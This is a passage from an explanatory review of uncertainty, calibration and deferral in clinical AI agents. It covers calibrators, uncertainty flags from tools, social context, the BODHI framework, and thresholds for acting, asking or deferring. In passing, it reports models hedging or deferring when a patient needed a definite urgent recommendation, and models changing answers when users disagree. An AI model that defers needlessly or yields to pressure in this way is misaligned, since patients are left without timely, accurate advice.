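| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

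On simple facts, temperature scaling achieved nearly the same ECE as the new method, but the new method was better at separating good runs from bad. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the new method greatly reduced ECE but barely raised AUROC, so it mostly corrected the general level of confidence and barely improved at predicting which runs would fail.

A calibrator trained on one kind of task sometimes worked on another. Training on SimpleQA gave an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than training on HotpotQA, but 0.304 on GPQA. Training on multiple-choice questions gave 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that require tools. Its ECE of 0.118 was better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA, but its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from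 always reporting 50% confidence.

None of the eight test sets consisted of clinical cases. The method transferred poorly between unlike tasks, which suggests that a developer would need to collect checked clinical runs before relying on it. The method also requires access to token probabilities. The tests scored finished runs, which suits an agent that drafts a prescription and waits, but the score comes too late if the agent has already sent the prescription.

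### Confidence during a consultation

In a consultation, much of the new information comes from the patient. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as they revealed more of each case. GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose with accuracy, and the correlation between the two across the six levels of information was 0.98 to 0.99 on all three sets of cases. In the synthetic consultations, how often the model repeated the same answer correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.11).

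As with MedConf, these correlations don't establish calibration. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) notes that most calibration research covers single questions, and proposes testing whether confidence stays calibrated from turn to turn, though in general conversation rather than medicine. It also warns that models easily change their answers when a user disagrees. If a patient with chest pain says "I'm sure it's just heartburn", the agent has learned the patient's opinion but no new symptom, so its confidence in a heart problem should hardly change.

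A developer can partly check whether an agent's confidence is calibrated across steps without knowing any diagnoses. Ren and colleagues illustrate unreliable confidence with an invented agent that is 98% confident of appendicitis until the patient mentions diarrhoea, and then 95% confident of a urinary tract infection. One such reversal could be bad luck, but frequent reversals are a warning. Suppose an agent is 98% confident in its first diagnosis for 1,000 patients, and later lowers its confidence in that diagnosis to 50% or less for 100 of them. If the later confidence is calibrated, the first diagnosis was wrong for at least 50 patients. If the early confidence was calibrated, it was wrong for only 20, so the early and later confidence can't both be calibrated.

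### Passing a tool's uncertainty to an agent

Agents also depend on other software, and a tool's uncertainty estimates are useful only if the agent acts on them. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) tested this with a chest X-ray classifier in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*. They trained the classifier on 137,593 images to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. For each finding, it gave a probability and, using Monte Carlo dropout, a measure of how much that probability varied over 30 runs.

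The classifier's confidence alone separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, and adding the uncertainty measure raised this slightly, to 0.77.

The researchers then gave 500 cases to an agent based on GPT-5.1. For each finding, the agent could commit to the classifier's answer or escalate, which here meant ordering a further check such as a second reading by a radiologist or a CT scan. It saw every case in four conditions, for a total of 2,000 consultations and about 16,000 decisions. The conditions varied in two ways:

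| | Classifier's prediction only | Prediction and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | The probability for each finding | The probability, its variation, and typical values of that variation |
| Binary flag | "Elevated risk" or "normal", computed from the prediction | "Elevated risk" or "normal", computed from both |

The researchers produced the flag with a logistic regression that estimated each finding's risk of error. They fitted it on separate images and chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The prompts were otherwise identical.

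With the prediction and uncertainty as raw numbers, the agent escalated 63% of the classifier's errors. With the same information as a flag, it escalated 79%. The difference was largest for what the researchers called unreliable findings, those with above-median uncertainty:

| Unreliable findings | Raw numbers | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 66% | 84% |
| Confident misdiagnoses | 8.5% | 2.7% |

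A confident misdiagnosis is one where the agent committed to an answer that disagreed with the radiologist's label. Little changed for the reliable findings.

Part of the improvement came from the agent committing less often. It committed to 34% of unreliable findings with the raw numbers and 16% with the flag. Cutting commitments by that much at random would have reduced confident misdiagnoses from 8.5% to about 4%. The remaining drop, to 2.7%, reflects better choices about when to commit. Per 100 unreliable findings, the flag led to 18 more checks and about six fewer confident misdiagnoses. That tradeoff seems reasonable if the checks are second readings, but less so if they are CT scans.

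Hauke and colleagues conclude that a specialist model should do the numerical reasoning and give the agent a decision. Their experiment supports the flag over the raw numbers, but not necessarily over every other format. The flag also gave the agent information it otherwise lacked, because the logistic regression had learned from labelled images how the numbers relate to errors. A calibrated probability, such as "30% risk of error", would have given the agent the same information without making the decision for it, but the researchers didn't test one. A flag also has the same cut-off whether a mistake would be harmless or fatal, whereas an agent with a probability could take the stakes into account.

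The dropout measure accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers computed the flag from the prediction alone, it still raised the share of errors escalated by 11 percentage points over the raw prediction.

All the images came from one institution, and the clinical support was simulated. GPT-5.1 both acted as the agent and wrote the clinicians' request notes. No clinician assessed the agent's decisions, and the study didn't establish what the extra checks would have found. The study is good evidence that the format of a tool's uncertainty can change an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that patients would benefit.

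### When agents pass cases to one another

Some systems divide a case among several agents, which creates more points where one agent may fail to pass on its uncertainty to another. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) discusses a system for interpreting heart ultrasound scans. One agent may leave out a critical detail when it summarises a patient for the next agent. Agents may also interpret the same number differently. For example, a general triage agent could treat a heart rate of 140 as an emergency, while a paediatric agent would recognise it as normal for a newborn. These are examples of what could go wrong rather than measured failures.

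An agent can lose track of its own uncertainty in the same way. Lin and colleagues warn that if an agent saves a tentative guess to its memory without the confidence attached, it may later treat the guess as a fact. "Possibly allergic to penicillin" could become "allergic to penicillin", and every agent that shares the memory would then avoid the drug. Saving the source and confidence with each entry would let a later agent check the claim.

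Developers sometimes ask several agents the same question and trust the answer if they agree. As with an ensemble, agreement is worth less if they share the same mistakes. Suppose two agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients:

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Only one right | 32 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 94% | 83% |

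If two agents make independent errors, their agreement raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 94%. If they share most of their errors, agreement raises the chance only to 83%, even though they agree far more often. If they made exactly the same errors, the second agent would add no information and the chance would stay at 80%.

Agents built on the same model, or on models trained on similar data, are likely to resemble the right-hand column. Letting them talk to one another can make the problem worse, because one confident but mistaken message may persuade the rest. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues that tests whether an agent would have voted differently without seeing the others' messages and, if so, gives that vote less weight. This detects copied answers, but not mistakes the agents would have made on their own because they learned from the same texts.

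Using agents with different specialisms may improve calibration. Lin and colleagues cite work by Martinez in which a panel of specialist agents with a consistency check improved calibration on medical questions. They attribute the improvement to specialists making more independent errors than copies of one generalist. A developer can test this for a particular panel by counting how often its members are wrong about the same patients.

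## How should an agent treat what it does not know about a patient's life?

Take an invented patient whose blood pressure has stayed high on two different drugs. A clinical agent recommends a third, with 90% confidence that it will help. That figure is right for patients who take their tablets. But suppose that 40% of patients in this position can't afford them. The drug helps only those who take it, so

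P(helps) = P(takes it) × P(helps | takes it) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

The agent is right about the drug but overconfident by 36 percentage points. Its confidence is based only on the patient's record, which does not mention that the patient is short of money.

The figure can be 40% even if few patients can't afford their tablets, because those patients make up a much larger share of the people whose treatment fails. Suppose that 100 of 15,000 patients can't afford tablets, and that each of the first two drugs helps 90% of the people who take it. Both drugs fail for all 100 who can't afford them. If the drugs fail independently, both also fail for 1% of the other 14,900, or 149 patients. So 40% of the 249 patients who seem to need a third drug couldn't afford the first two. The share would be lower if blood pressure that resists one drug tended to resist another.

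Asking about cost would remove most of this uncertainty, but more research on the drug wouldn't. The answers would divide every 100 such patients into 60 with a 90% chance of benefit and 40 with none. The average uncertainty about whether the drug will help would fall from 0.995 bits to 0.28 bits, so most of the original uncertainty is epistemic.

Health records often lack information about a patient's life. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* cites studies showing that clinicians often don't assess how well patients manage everyday tasks, and often don't record it when they do. The MIT News article *How to create “humble” AI* reports that most diagnostic AI systems are trained on electronic records that weren't designed for that purpose.

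*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that all reasoning starts from a choice of what to include, and that the calculation itself cannot reveal what was left out. It recommends stating the conditions a judgement depends on, rather than adding doubt to everything. For the blood-pressure patient, the agent could report "90% if you take it every day" instead of "90%". The patient or a clinician could then check whether the condition holds.

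### How often physicians miss the problem

Physicians also make contextual errors, which are plans that suit the disease but not the patient's circumstances. For example, a physician might raise the dose of an insulin the patient has stopped taking because of its price.

In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) measured these errors by sending actors posing as patients to 111 internists at 14 US practices. Each actor gave one hint of a medical complication and one hint of a social problem, such as trouble with transport, money or caring for a relative. If the physician followed up, the actor's scripted answer sometimes revealed a problem that should change the plan and sometimes didn't. A physician would therefore go wrong in some visits by assuming the worst from the hint and in others by ignoring it.

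The physicians followed up 63% of the medical hints but only 51% of the social ones.

| Complication behind the hints | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Medical only | 38% |
| Social only | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Failing to ask explains only part of the drop from 73% to 22%. The physicians asked about 51% of the social problems. If they had then planned as well as they did in the uncomplicated visits, about 37% of their plans would have been error-free. Some physicians evidently heard about the problem and didn't act on it.

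The study used only four scenarios, and every visit contained an opportunity for error, so its error rates don't reflect ordinary practice. Weiner has since estimated that contextual errors occur in about 15% of medical encounters. These errors also waste money. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* describes a study of 400 visits by actors in which internists who overlooked the clues were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 a visit.

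In a later study, real patients recorded their visits. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) analysed 4,496 visits with 666 clinicians at six US Veterans Affairs centres. Trained listeners found 6,860 hints of trouble in the recordings and medical records, such as missed appointments or worsening diabetes. Clinicians asked about 55% of the hints and uncovered 2,164 problems, and patients volunteered another 821. The clinicians' plans addressed 71% of these problems.

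The 71% leaves out the problems that nobody mentioned. If problems lay behind the hints that clinicians ignored as often as behind the ones they pursued, about 950 problems never came to light, and the share that clinicians dealt with falls to about 54%. The true figure is probably between the two, because clinicians are more likely to ask when they suspect a problem.

In one recorded case, a patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, rose from 7.2 to 9.1. The physician asked why and learned that someone had twice stolen the patient's medicines from their apartment entrance. The clinic arranged for the patient to collect them from its pharmacy, and the HbA1c fell to 7.4. An agent that saw only the laboratory result might have recommended a higher dose, confident, with good reason, that higher doses lower glucose.

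Overall, the sign of trouble had improved four to six months later in 73% of cases where the plan dealt with the underlying problem, and in 46% where it didn't. Problems that are easy to plan for may also be more likely to clear up by themselves, which could explain part of this difference.

These errors also affect how developers measure calibration. Weiner and colleagues point out that medical records rarely reveal such errors. A physician who raises the dose of an insulin the patient can't afford will record a reasonable response to high glucose, without mentioning a cost they never asked about. An evaluator who judges an agent against such records will count the same dose increase as correct, even if the patient's diabetes gets worse.

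### Giving clinicians the missing information

If physicians don't ask, software can collect the information for them. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 452 primary-care visits in Chicago (*Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, 2022). Patients answered seven questions beforehand about difficulties with medicines, appointments, equipment and other parts of their care. In 177 of the visits, but not the other 275, the clinician saw these answers in the notes, together with warning signs from the record.

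| | Usual care | With patients' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician asked about a hint | 50.2% | 59.4% |
| Plan dealt with a known problem | 50.1% | 57.7% |
| Sign of trouble later improved | 48.5% | 42.6% |

The information improved the clinicians' questions and plans but not the patients' outcomes. The published outcome comparison adjusted for whether the plan dealt with the problem, which excludes the main way the tool could have helped patients, but the unadjusted figures in the last row show no sign of a benefit either.

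The trial was too small to rule out an improvement in patients' outcomes. The tool led to a suitable plan in 7.6 more cases per 100. If each of those plans raised the chance of improvement by 27 percentage points, as the 2020 comparison would suggest, the overall improvement rate would rise by only about 2 percentage points. A trial would need many thousands of visits to detect that reliably.

A clinical agent could ask every patient all seven questions. But even when the software displayed patients' answers, the clinicians in this trial failed to address about 42% of the known problems. A developer therefore has to test both whether an agent asks the questions and whether its plan changes when the answers do.

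### Do language models ask?

In the little evidence available, language models seldom ask clarifying questions unless instructed to. *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, 2026) tested two small, older models on 200 difficult cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. GPT-4.1-mini asked an appropriate clarifying question in 7.8% of its responses, and GPT-4o-mini never did. These figures cover questions of every kind, so they don't measure how often a model would ask about money or family.

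Maximin Lange, one of the researchers, describes a similar pattern in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). A model would make a fluent recommendation for a patient whose circumstances were outside its training data, and give it the same numerical confidence as it would for a textbook case. This is an observation rather than a measurement, but it fits the blood-pressure example, where nothing in the agent's calculation would lower its confidence for a patient who can't pay.

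Models may be better at using context already in a conversation. OpenAI measured how often its models failed to adapt their advice to health conditions in the user's region. GPT-4o failed in 13.7% of the relevant HealthBench conversations, o3 in 6.2%, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning in none. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they concern differences between regions more than differences between patients in the same area.

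### BODHI and the Epistemic Virtue Score

Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI, a framework meant to make medical AI systems ask more questions and admit more doubt. It comes from MIT Critical Data, an international research consortium led from MIT. The consortium's theoretical paper expands the name as Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble and Inquiring, while the engineering paper uses Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble and Inquisitive.

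The tested version consists of instructions to an existing model, with no retraining. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* describes two passes. In the first, the model classifies the task, estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two questions and notes any danger signs. In the second, it writes its response to the clinician, following one of four approaches that depend on its confidence and the complexity of the case. The names of the approaches come from MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*:

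| | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| Low confidence | Clarify and review | Escalate to a human expert |

According to MIT News, Janan Arslan and Kurt Benke designed the framework's Epistemic Virtue Score as a check to keep a system's confidence in line with the uncertainty and complexity of each case. If confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system should point out the mismatch, then request a specific test or detail of the patient's history, or recommend a specialist. MIT News gives no formula for the score and no figures on whether it predicts errors.

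Any score of this kind needs an estimate of how much confidence the evidence supports. If the same model produces both that estimate and the original confidence, both can omit the same factor. With the blood-pressure patient, a model that leaves out cost would report 90% confidence, rate the evidence as strong, and find no mismatch. Because the case looks simple, the model would then proceed under the table's rules. The first pass could prevent this, but only if the model listed cost among the missing information.

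The results for the two models were:

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an appropriate clarifying question | 7.8% → 97.3% | 0.0% → 73.5% |
| Overall HealthBench score | 2.5% → 19.1% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Communication score | Down about 12 points | Down about 12 points |

The change in the first row is large, and a developer could achieve it easily. But the instructions tell the model to ask questions, so the result mainly shows that the model follows instructions. It asks questions in 97.3% of its responses, which is hardly selective. To find out whether it can ask only when information is missing, the researchers would need to add matching cases with nothing missing, like the complete refill requests in Zheng and colleagues' test, and count the unnecessary questions. The example on PyPI's *BODHI* page, where developers can download the software, is a question about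 shortness of breath for a user with chest pain, and the page lists adapting to cultural contexts as future work.

The published effect sizes are also less impressive than they look. The effect size for GPT-4.1-mini's questions is 16.38, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. An effect size is the change divided by a standard deviation, so a rise of 89.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. Single yes-or-no results at these rates have a standard deviation of at least 16 points. The 5.5 points therefore probably measure the variation between five repeats of the whole test, from which we can learn little about how the benefit varies between patients.

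The gain in overall score is also modest compared with the differences between models. OpenAI reports that its older reasoning model o3 scored 31.6% on the same set of difficult conversations without BODHI, though the two tests may have differed in other ways. The Brighter Side of News reports that the researchers regard the lower communication scores as an expected drawback of hedging and asking questions.

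The theoretical and tested versions of the framework treat stakes differently. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026), the theoretical paper, classifies cases by complexity and by how much harm a mistake could do, and high stakes alone are enough to send a case to a human, however simple it looks. The tested version replaces stakes with the model's confidence and relies on the first pass to detect danger signs. A routine lisinopril renewal for a patient with an unrecorded pregnancy would look simple, and the model would be confident. The theoretical version could refer it to a clinician because of the possible harm to the foetus, while the tested version might proceed.

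*Beyond overconfidence* contains no experiments, and its researchers acknowledge that its example of a humble diagnostic system is largely fictional. In July 2026, Lange said that researchers had tested BODHI only on written cases. The team plans to build it into systems based on MIMIC, the US hospital database, and to introduce it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health. MIT Critical Data labels its curiosity and humility modules "validated" but also calls the results preliminary. The evidence for humility is that GPT-4.1-mini hedged more often, but it may have hedged equally on right and wrong answers. A reliability diagram or an AUROC would be better evidence.

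### What a question can settle

Suppose an agent does ask good questions. Whether the answers help depends on what it doesn't know:

| Missing | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the patient would tell it | The tablets cost too much | Ask, then change the plan |
| A fact nobody will tell it | The patient's partner controls the money, and the patient is afraid to say so | Offer a plan that works either way, or a private conversation with somebody the patient trusts |
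| A preference | The patient would accept a higher risk of stroke to avoid a side effect | Explain the options and let the patient choose |

Asking a patient about a fact settles it only if the patient is willing to tell the agent the truth. In the earlier example of 100 patients who may need a third blood-pressure drug, 40 can't afford it. If half of those 40 are too embarrassed to admit it, 80 patients will tell the agent that they can pay, but only 60 can, and the drug will help 54 of them. An agent that believes all 80 will be 90% confident that the drug will help each one, but it will be right for only 67.5% of them. Asking reduces its overconfidence from 36 percentage points to 22.5.

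Repeating the question may not help, and pressing the patient could do harm. Patients are entitled to keep things from a computer system, particularly if they don't know who will read the record. The developer can estimate how often patients hold back, for example by comparing their answers with later prescription refills, and lower the agent's confidence accordingly. Deferring to a clinician may help if the clinician asks the question and the patient trusts them more than the agent.

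A preference is different because there may be no fact to discover yet. Suppose a bus driver with high blood pressure could take a diuretic, a drug that increases urination. An agent that knows his job might predict with 85% confidence that he would refuse it, and that confidence could be well calibrated. The agent still shouldn't rule the drug out for him. He may decide that a lower risk of stroke is worth the inconvenience, and he may not know his own view until somebody explains the risk. More data about other bus drivers would improve the prediction, but the agent should still leave the decision to him.

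Bioethics Today's *Computer Says* suggests that AI systems should prompt clinicians to reflect on circumstances that are hard to describe formally. This suits an agent that advises a clinician, but an agent that acts alone can prompt only the patient.

Any fixed list of questions will also miss things. *On paper it was a surgical success* reports interviews with medical specialists about patients' circumstances. The specialists mentioned only five of the twelve areas of life in Weiner's model of patient context, and the researchers had to add two areas, sexuality and meaning, that the model lacked. An agent could end its list with an open question, such as whether anything would make the plan difficult to follow, but this would work only if the patient recognised the problem and was willing to mention it.

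### When social information should change the advice

Asking for more social information creates another risk, which is that the agent will use it badly. Some details should change a recommendation, while others only bias it. The same detail can do either, depending on the decision:

| What the agent learns | Decision | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient lives in a hostel | Whether sudden chest pain needs urgent assessment | No |
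| The patient lives in a hostel | Whether to prescribe insulin that needs a fridge | Yes, if the patient has no fridge |
| The patient has little money | Whether repeated high readings indicate high blood pressure | No |
| The patient has little money | Which of two drugs to prescribe | Yes, if the patient can't afford one of them |

In the rows where the advice should change, one option would fail for this patient for a specific reason. Living in a hostel does not change whether chest pain is dangerous, so a model that treats the pain as less serious because of it is responding to a stereotype.

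Developers can test for both errors with pairs of cases that differ only in the social description. The advice should stay the same in some pairs and change in others. Both kinds are necessary because a model that ignored every social detail would pass all the pairs of the first kind but would also prescribe tablets that patients can't afford. Shin and colleagues used part of this design when they asked each radiology question with and without the patient's personal details. The actors in the 2010 study tested physicians in a similar way, by giving the same hint whether or not there was a real problem behind it.

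A test for bias should check whether changes in a model's advice are justified, not just count how often they occur. Suppose a model changes its treatment plan in 20% of cases when the description says that the patient is poor. Switching to drugs the patient could afford may be good care, but no longer recommending a scan that the patient's insurance would cover probably isn't. Clinicians would have to decide in advance which changes are justified.

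### The case against collecting more

Critics could object that more social data means less privacy and more stereotyping. Details of debt, violence at home or immigration status can hurt a patient if they leak or if an insurer or employer sees them. Physicians seem to share the concern about privacy. In an American Medical Association survey that Managed Healthcare Executive cites, privacy was the only area in which more physicians expected AI to be harmful than expected it to be helpful or neutral.

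Developers can check for some leaks before release. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* includes a privacy audit of medical models, in which an AI judge agreed with physicians on 186 of 200 sampled responses. Such an audit can catch a model that reveals private information in its answers, but it can't protect a database from theft or stop a company from selling the data.

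The objection about stereotyping is strongest when an agent guesses instead of asking. Suppose the agent knows from a patient's postcode that 40% of people there can't afford the third blood-pressure drug. A cheaper drug that everyone can afford helps 75% of those who take it. For 100 patients, the results would be:

| What the agent does | Patients helped |
|---|---|
| Prescribes the better drug to everyone | 54 |
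| Prescribes the cheaper drug to everyone | 75 |
| Asks about money, and everyone answers truthfully | 84 |
| Asks about money, and half of those who can't pay conceal it | 69 |

Prescribing the cheaper drug based on postcode helps more people than ignoring money, so a system trained only on average outcomes might learn to do it. But it gives 60 people a worse drug because of where they live. Asking patients whether they can afford the better drug helps more people and treats each patient as an individual, as long as they answer truthfully. If half of those who can't pay conceal it, asking helps fewer people than prescribing the cheaper drug to everyone.

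The agent can avoid much of this problem by asking about the choice of drug instead of the patient's finances. It could explain that one drug works slightly more often and the other costs less, give both prices, and ask which the patient would like. If patients choose according to what they can afford, 84 of the 100 still benefit, and none of them has to explain their debts to the agent. The record then shows a preference for the cheaper drug, which reveals less than a description of the patient's income.

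This won't work for every problem. An agent can't offer help with domestic violence as discreetly as it can offer a cheaper tablet, and it can't plan around a patient's failing eyesight without knowing about it. The developer can require that each question have at least one possible answer that would change the plan. If none would, the agent has no clinical reason to ask the question or store the answer.

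## When should an agent act, ask or defer?

A clinical agent that is 91% confident in a prescription renewal can send it, ask the patient another question or defer to a clinician. A sensible rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Four numbers decide between acting and deferring:

- p is the probability that the agent's action is right.
- L is the loss from a wrong action.
- D is the cost of deferral, including the clinician's time and the patient's wait.
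- h is the clinician's error rate on cases like this one.

If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If it defers, the cost is D plus h × L, because clinicians make mistakes too. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < D + h × L

which rearranges to

p > 1 − h − D/L

Suppose a wrong action costs 100 units, a deferral costs 2, and clinicians are wrong in 5% of these cases. The agent should then act alone only if its probability of being right is above 0.93. The table changes one number at a time:

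| Situation | L | D | h | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Clinicians are scarce | 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Mistakes do little harm | 10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Mistakes do extreme harm | 1,000 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.948 |
| Clinicians find these cases hard | 100 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

If mistakes were ten times as harmful, the threshold would barely rise, because the clinician's mistakes would be more harmful too. The threshold stays below 1 − h, which is 0.95 here, however large L is.

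The rule assumes that p is calibrated. If an agent reports 0.95 when the true probability is 0.85, it acts at an expected loss of 15, although deferring would have limited the loss to 7. The opposite error does less harm in this example, because an agent that reports 0.85 when the true probability is 0.95 defers at a loss of 7 instead of acting at an expected loss of 5. An agent that reports 0.99 when the true probability is 0.94 incurs no extra loss, because both numbers are above the threshold. The harm from miscalibration therefore depends on where it occurs relative to the threshold.

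### When one mistake is worse than another

A single L is too simple if treating a healthy patient does less harm than missing a disease. Medicine has had a formula for this since 1980, when Pauker and Kassirer published a treatment threshold. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as

treatment threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

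Here harm is how much worse off treatment leaves someone who doesn't have the disease, and benefit is how much better off it leaves someone who does. If harm is 20 and benefit is 100, a clinician should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 20/(20 + 100), or about 17%.

An agent that can defer should do so when the probability of disease falls in a middle range. Suppose deferring has an expected loss of 7, including the clinician's possible mistakes. Treating has a lower expected loss if the probability of disease is above 65%, since 0.35 × 20 = 7. Withholding treatment has a lower expected loss if the probability is below 7%. Between 7% and 65%, the agent should defer. It needs only 65% confidence that the patient has the disease to treat, but 93% confidence that the patient doesn't have it to withhold treatment, so a single confidence threshold for both decisions would be wrong.

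*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification* argues that a language model making such decisions should move its threshold in the right direction and by the right amount when the stated costs change. Rewording the same costs should make no difference. Developers can avoid relying on this ability by using ordinary software to apply the formula to the model's probability.

### The value of a question

Suppose p is 0.912, with the original costs. Acting costs 8.8 and deferring costs 7, so the agent should defer if those are its only options. But it could also ask the patient a question, which costs 1 unit of time and trouble. The answer raises p to 0.99 four times in five and otherwise lowers it to 0.6.

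| Answer | How often | p afterwards | Best choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 80% | 0.99 | Act | 1 |
| Worrying | 20% | 0.6 | Defer | 7 |

Asking the question has an expected loss of 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.2, less than half the loss from deferring immediately. Asking would be worthwhile as long as the question itself added a loss of less than 4.8.

This calculation assumes that clinicians do equally well after either answer. If the worrying cases are hard for them too, and they get 20% wrong, the expected loss from deferring one is 22 and the total rises to 6.2. Asking is then only slightly better than deferring at once.

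A question has value only if an answer could change the decision. Lin and colleagues describe a method that chooses the question expected to provide the most information, in bits, about what the user wants. This method can pick the wrong question when the aim is to choose an action. The question in the example provides 0.17 bits about whether the agent is right. A question that moves an agent's p from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, provides 0.30 bits, but the agent defers after either answer. Asking it delays the handover without changing the decision, though the answer might still help the clinician who receives the case.

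Waiting can give an agent information, as asking a question does, but some patients can't safely wait. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician reviewed 16 of a model's replies to patients. One reply matched the answer key, but the clinician considered it premature because only time would show whether the symptoms were subsiding. In another case, the clinician judged the model's hedging to be an inappropriate deferral because the patient needed a definite and urgent recommendation.

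Evaluators lose information if they count asking and deferring together as abstention. Suppose two agents each decline to answer 30 of 100 cases. One resolves 25 of them by asking a question and sends five to a clinician, while the other sends all 30. Their abstention rates are equal, but the second sends clinicians six times as many cases. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which tested language models on synthetic cases with incomplete evidence, found that separating the two actions revealed differences between models that a single abstention rate hid. For Qwen, the choice to decide, ask or defer produced a tradeoff between safety and autonomy rather than improving both. The study had no clinically validated way to tell whether a deferral was appropriate, so it couldn't count any deferral as correct.

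### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is older than modern AI. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition and his 1970 analysis of the tradeoff between errors and rejections. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives Chow's rule, under which a system rejects a case when the expected loss from answering is at least c, the loss from rejecting. If every error has a loss of 1, the system answers when the probability of its most likely answer is above 1 − c.

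Chow's rule doesn't depend on who handles the rejected case. If a developer sets c to D/L, or 0.02, the agent acts only when its confidence p is above 0.98. It would defer a patient at p = 0.95, for an expected loss of 7, although acting would have an expected loss of 5. Setting c to 0.07 corrects this, but only if clinicians are equally reliable on every kind of case.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, which includes the clinician's errors in the system's training objective. They prove that the older approach is the special case in which the human's loss is the same for every case. Their example is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send all the doubtful ones to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. For illustration,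 a model that is right 75% of the time has an expected loss of 25, while deferring to a doctor who is right 70% of the time has an expected loss of 32.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the most accurate system defers whenever the highest probability the model gives any answer is no greater than the expert's probability of being right. This is the cost rule with D set to zero, though their method also allows a cost for consulting the expert. They add "defer" to the model's possible answers and train the model on past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer.

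They also show why a developer might train the model and the deferral rule together. Suppose there are 600 common cases and 400 unusual ones. Clinicians are right on 99% of the common cases and 70% of the unusual ones. A simple model can learn only one kind well, reaching 95% accuracy on that kind and 60% on the other.

| System | Common cases right | Unusual cases right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
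| Model trained alone | 570 | 240 | 810 |
| Same model, with deferral added later | 594, by clinicians | 280, by clinicians | 874 |
| Model and deferral trained together | 594, by clinicians | 380, by the model | 974 |

A model trained separately from its deferral rule learns the common cases because there are more of them. Clinicians then outperform it on both common and rarer cases, so it contributes nothing. Training the model and the rule together lets the model specialise in the cases that clinicians find difficult. A company that rents a closed language model can't train it this way, and can only add a deferral rule afterwards.

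All these methods depend on good probability estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule does badly when those estimates contain significant errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which can compensate if, for example, a model is overconfident about one disease but not another.

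### Medical systems that defer

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built a system called CoDoC for reading medical images. It uses an existing diagnostic model's score to decide whether to accept that model's answer or defer to the ordinary clinical process. CoDoC estimates from past cases how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score, and defers to the clinicians where they did better. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores because the data are sparse; the 12,169 mammograms used to train the deferral rule included only 243 cancers.

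The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Normally, two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| System | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
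| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

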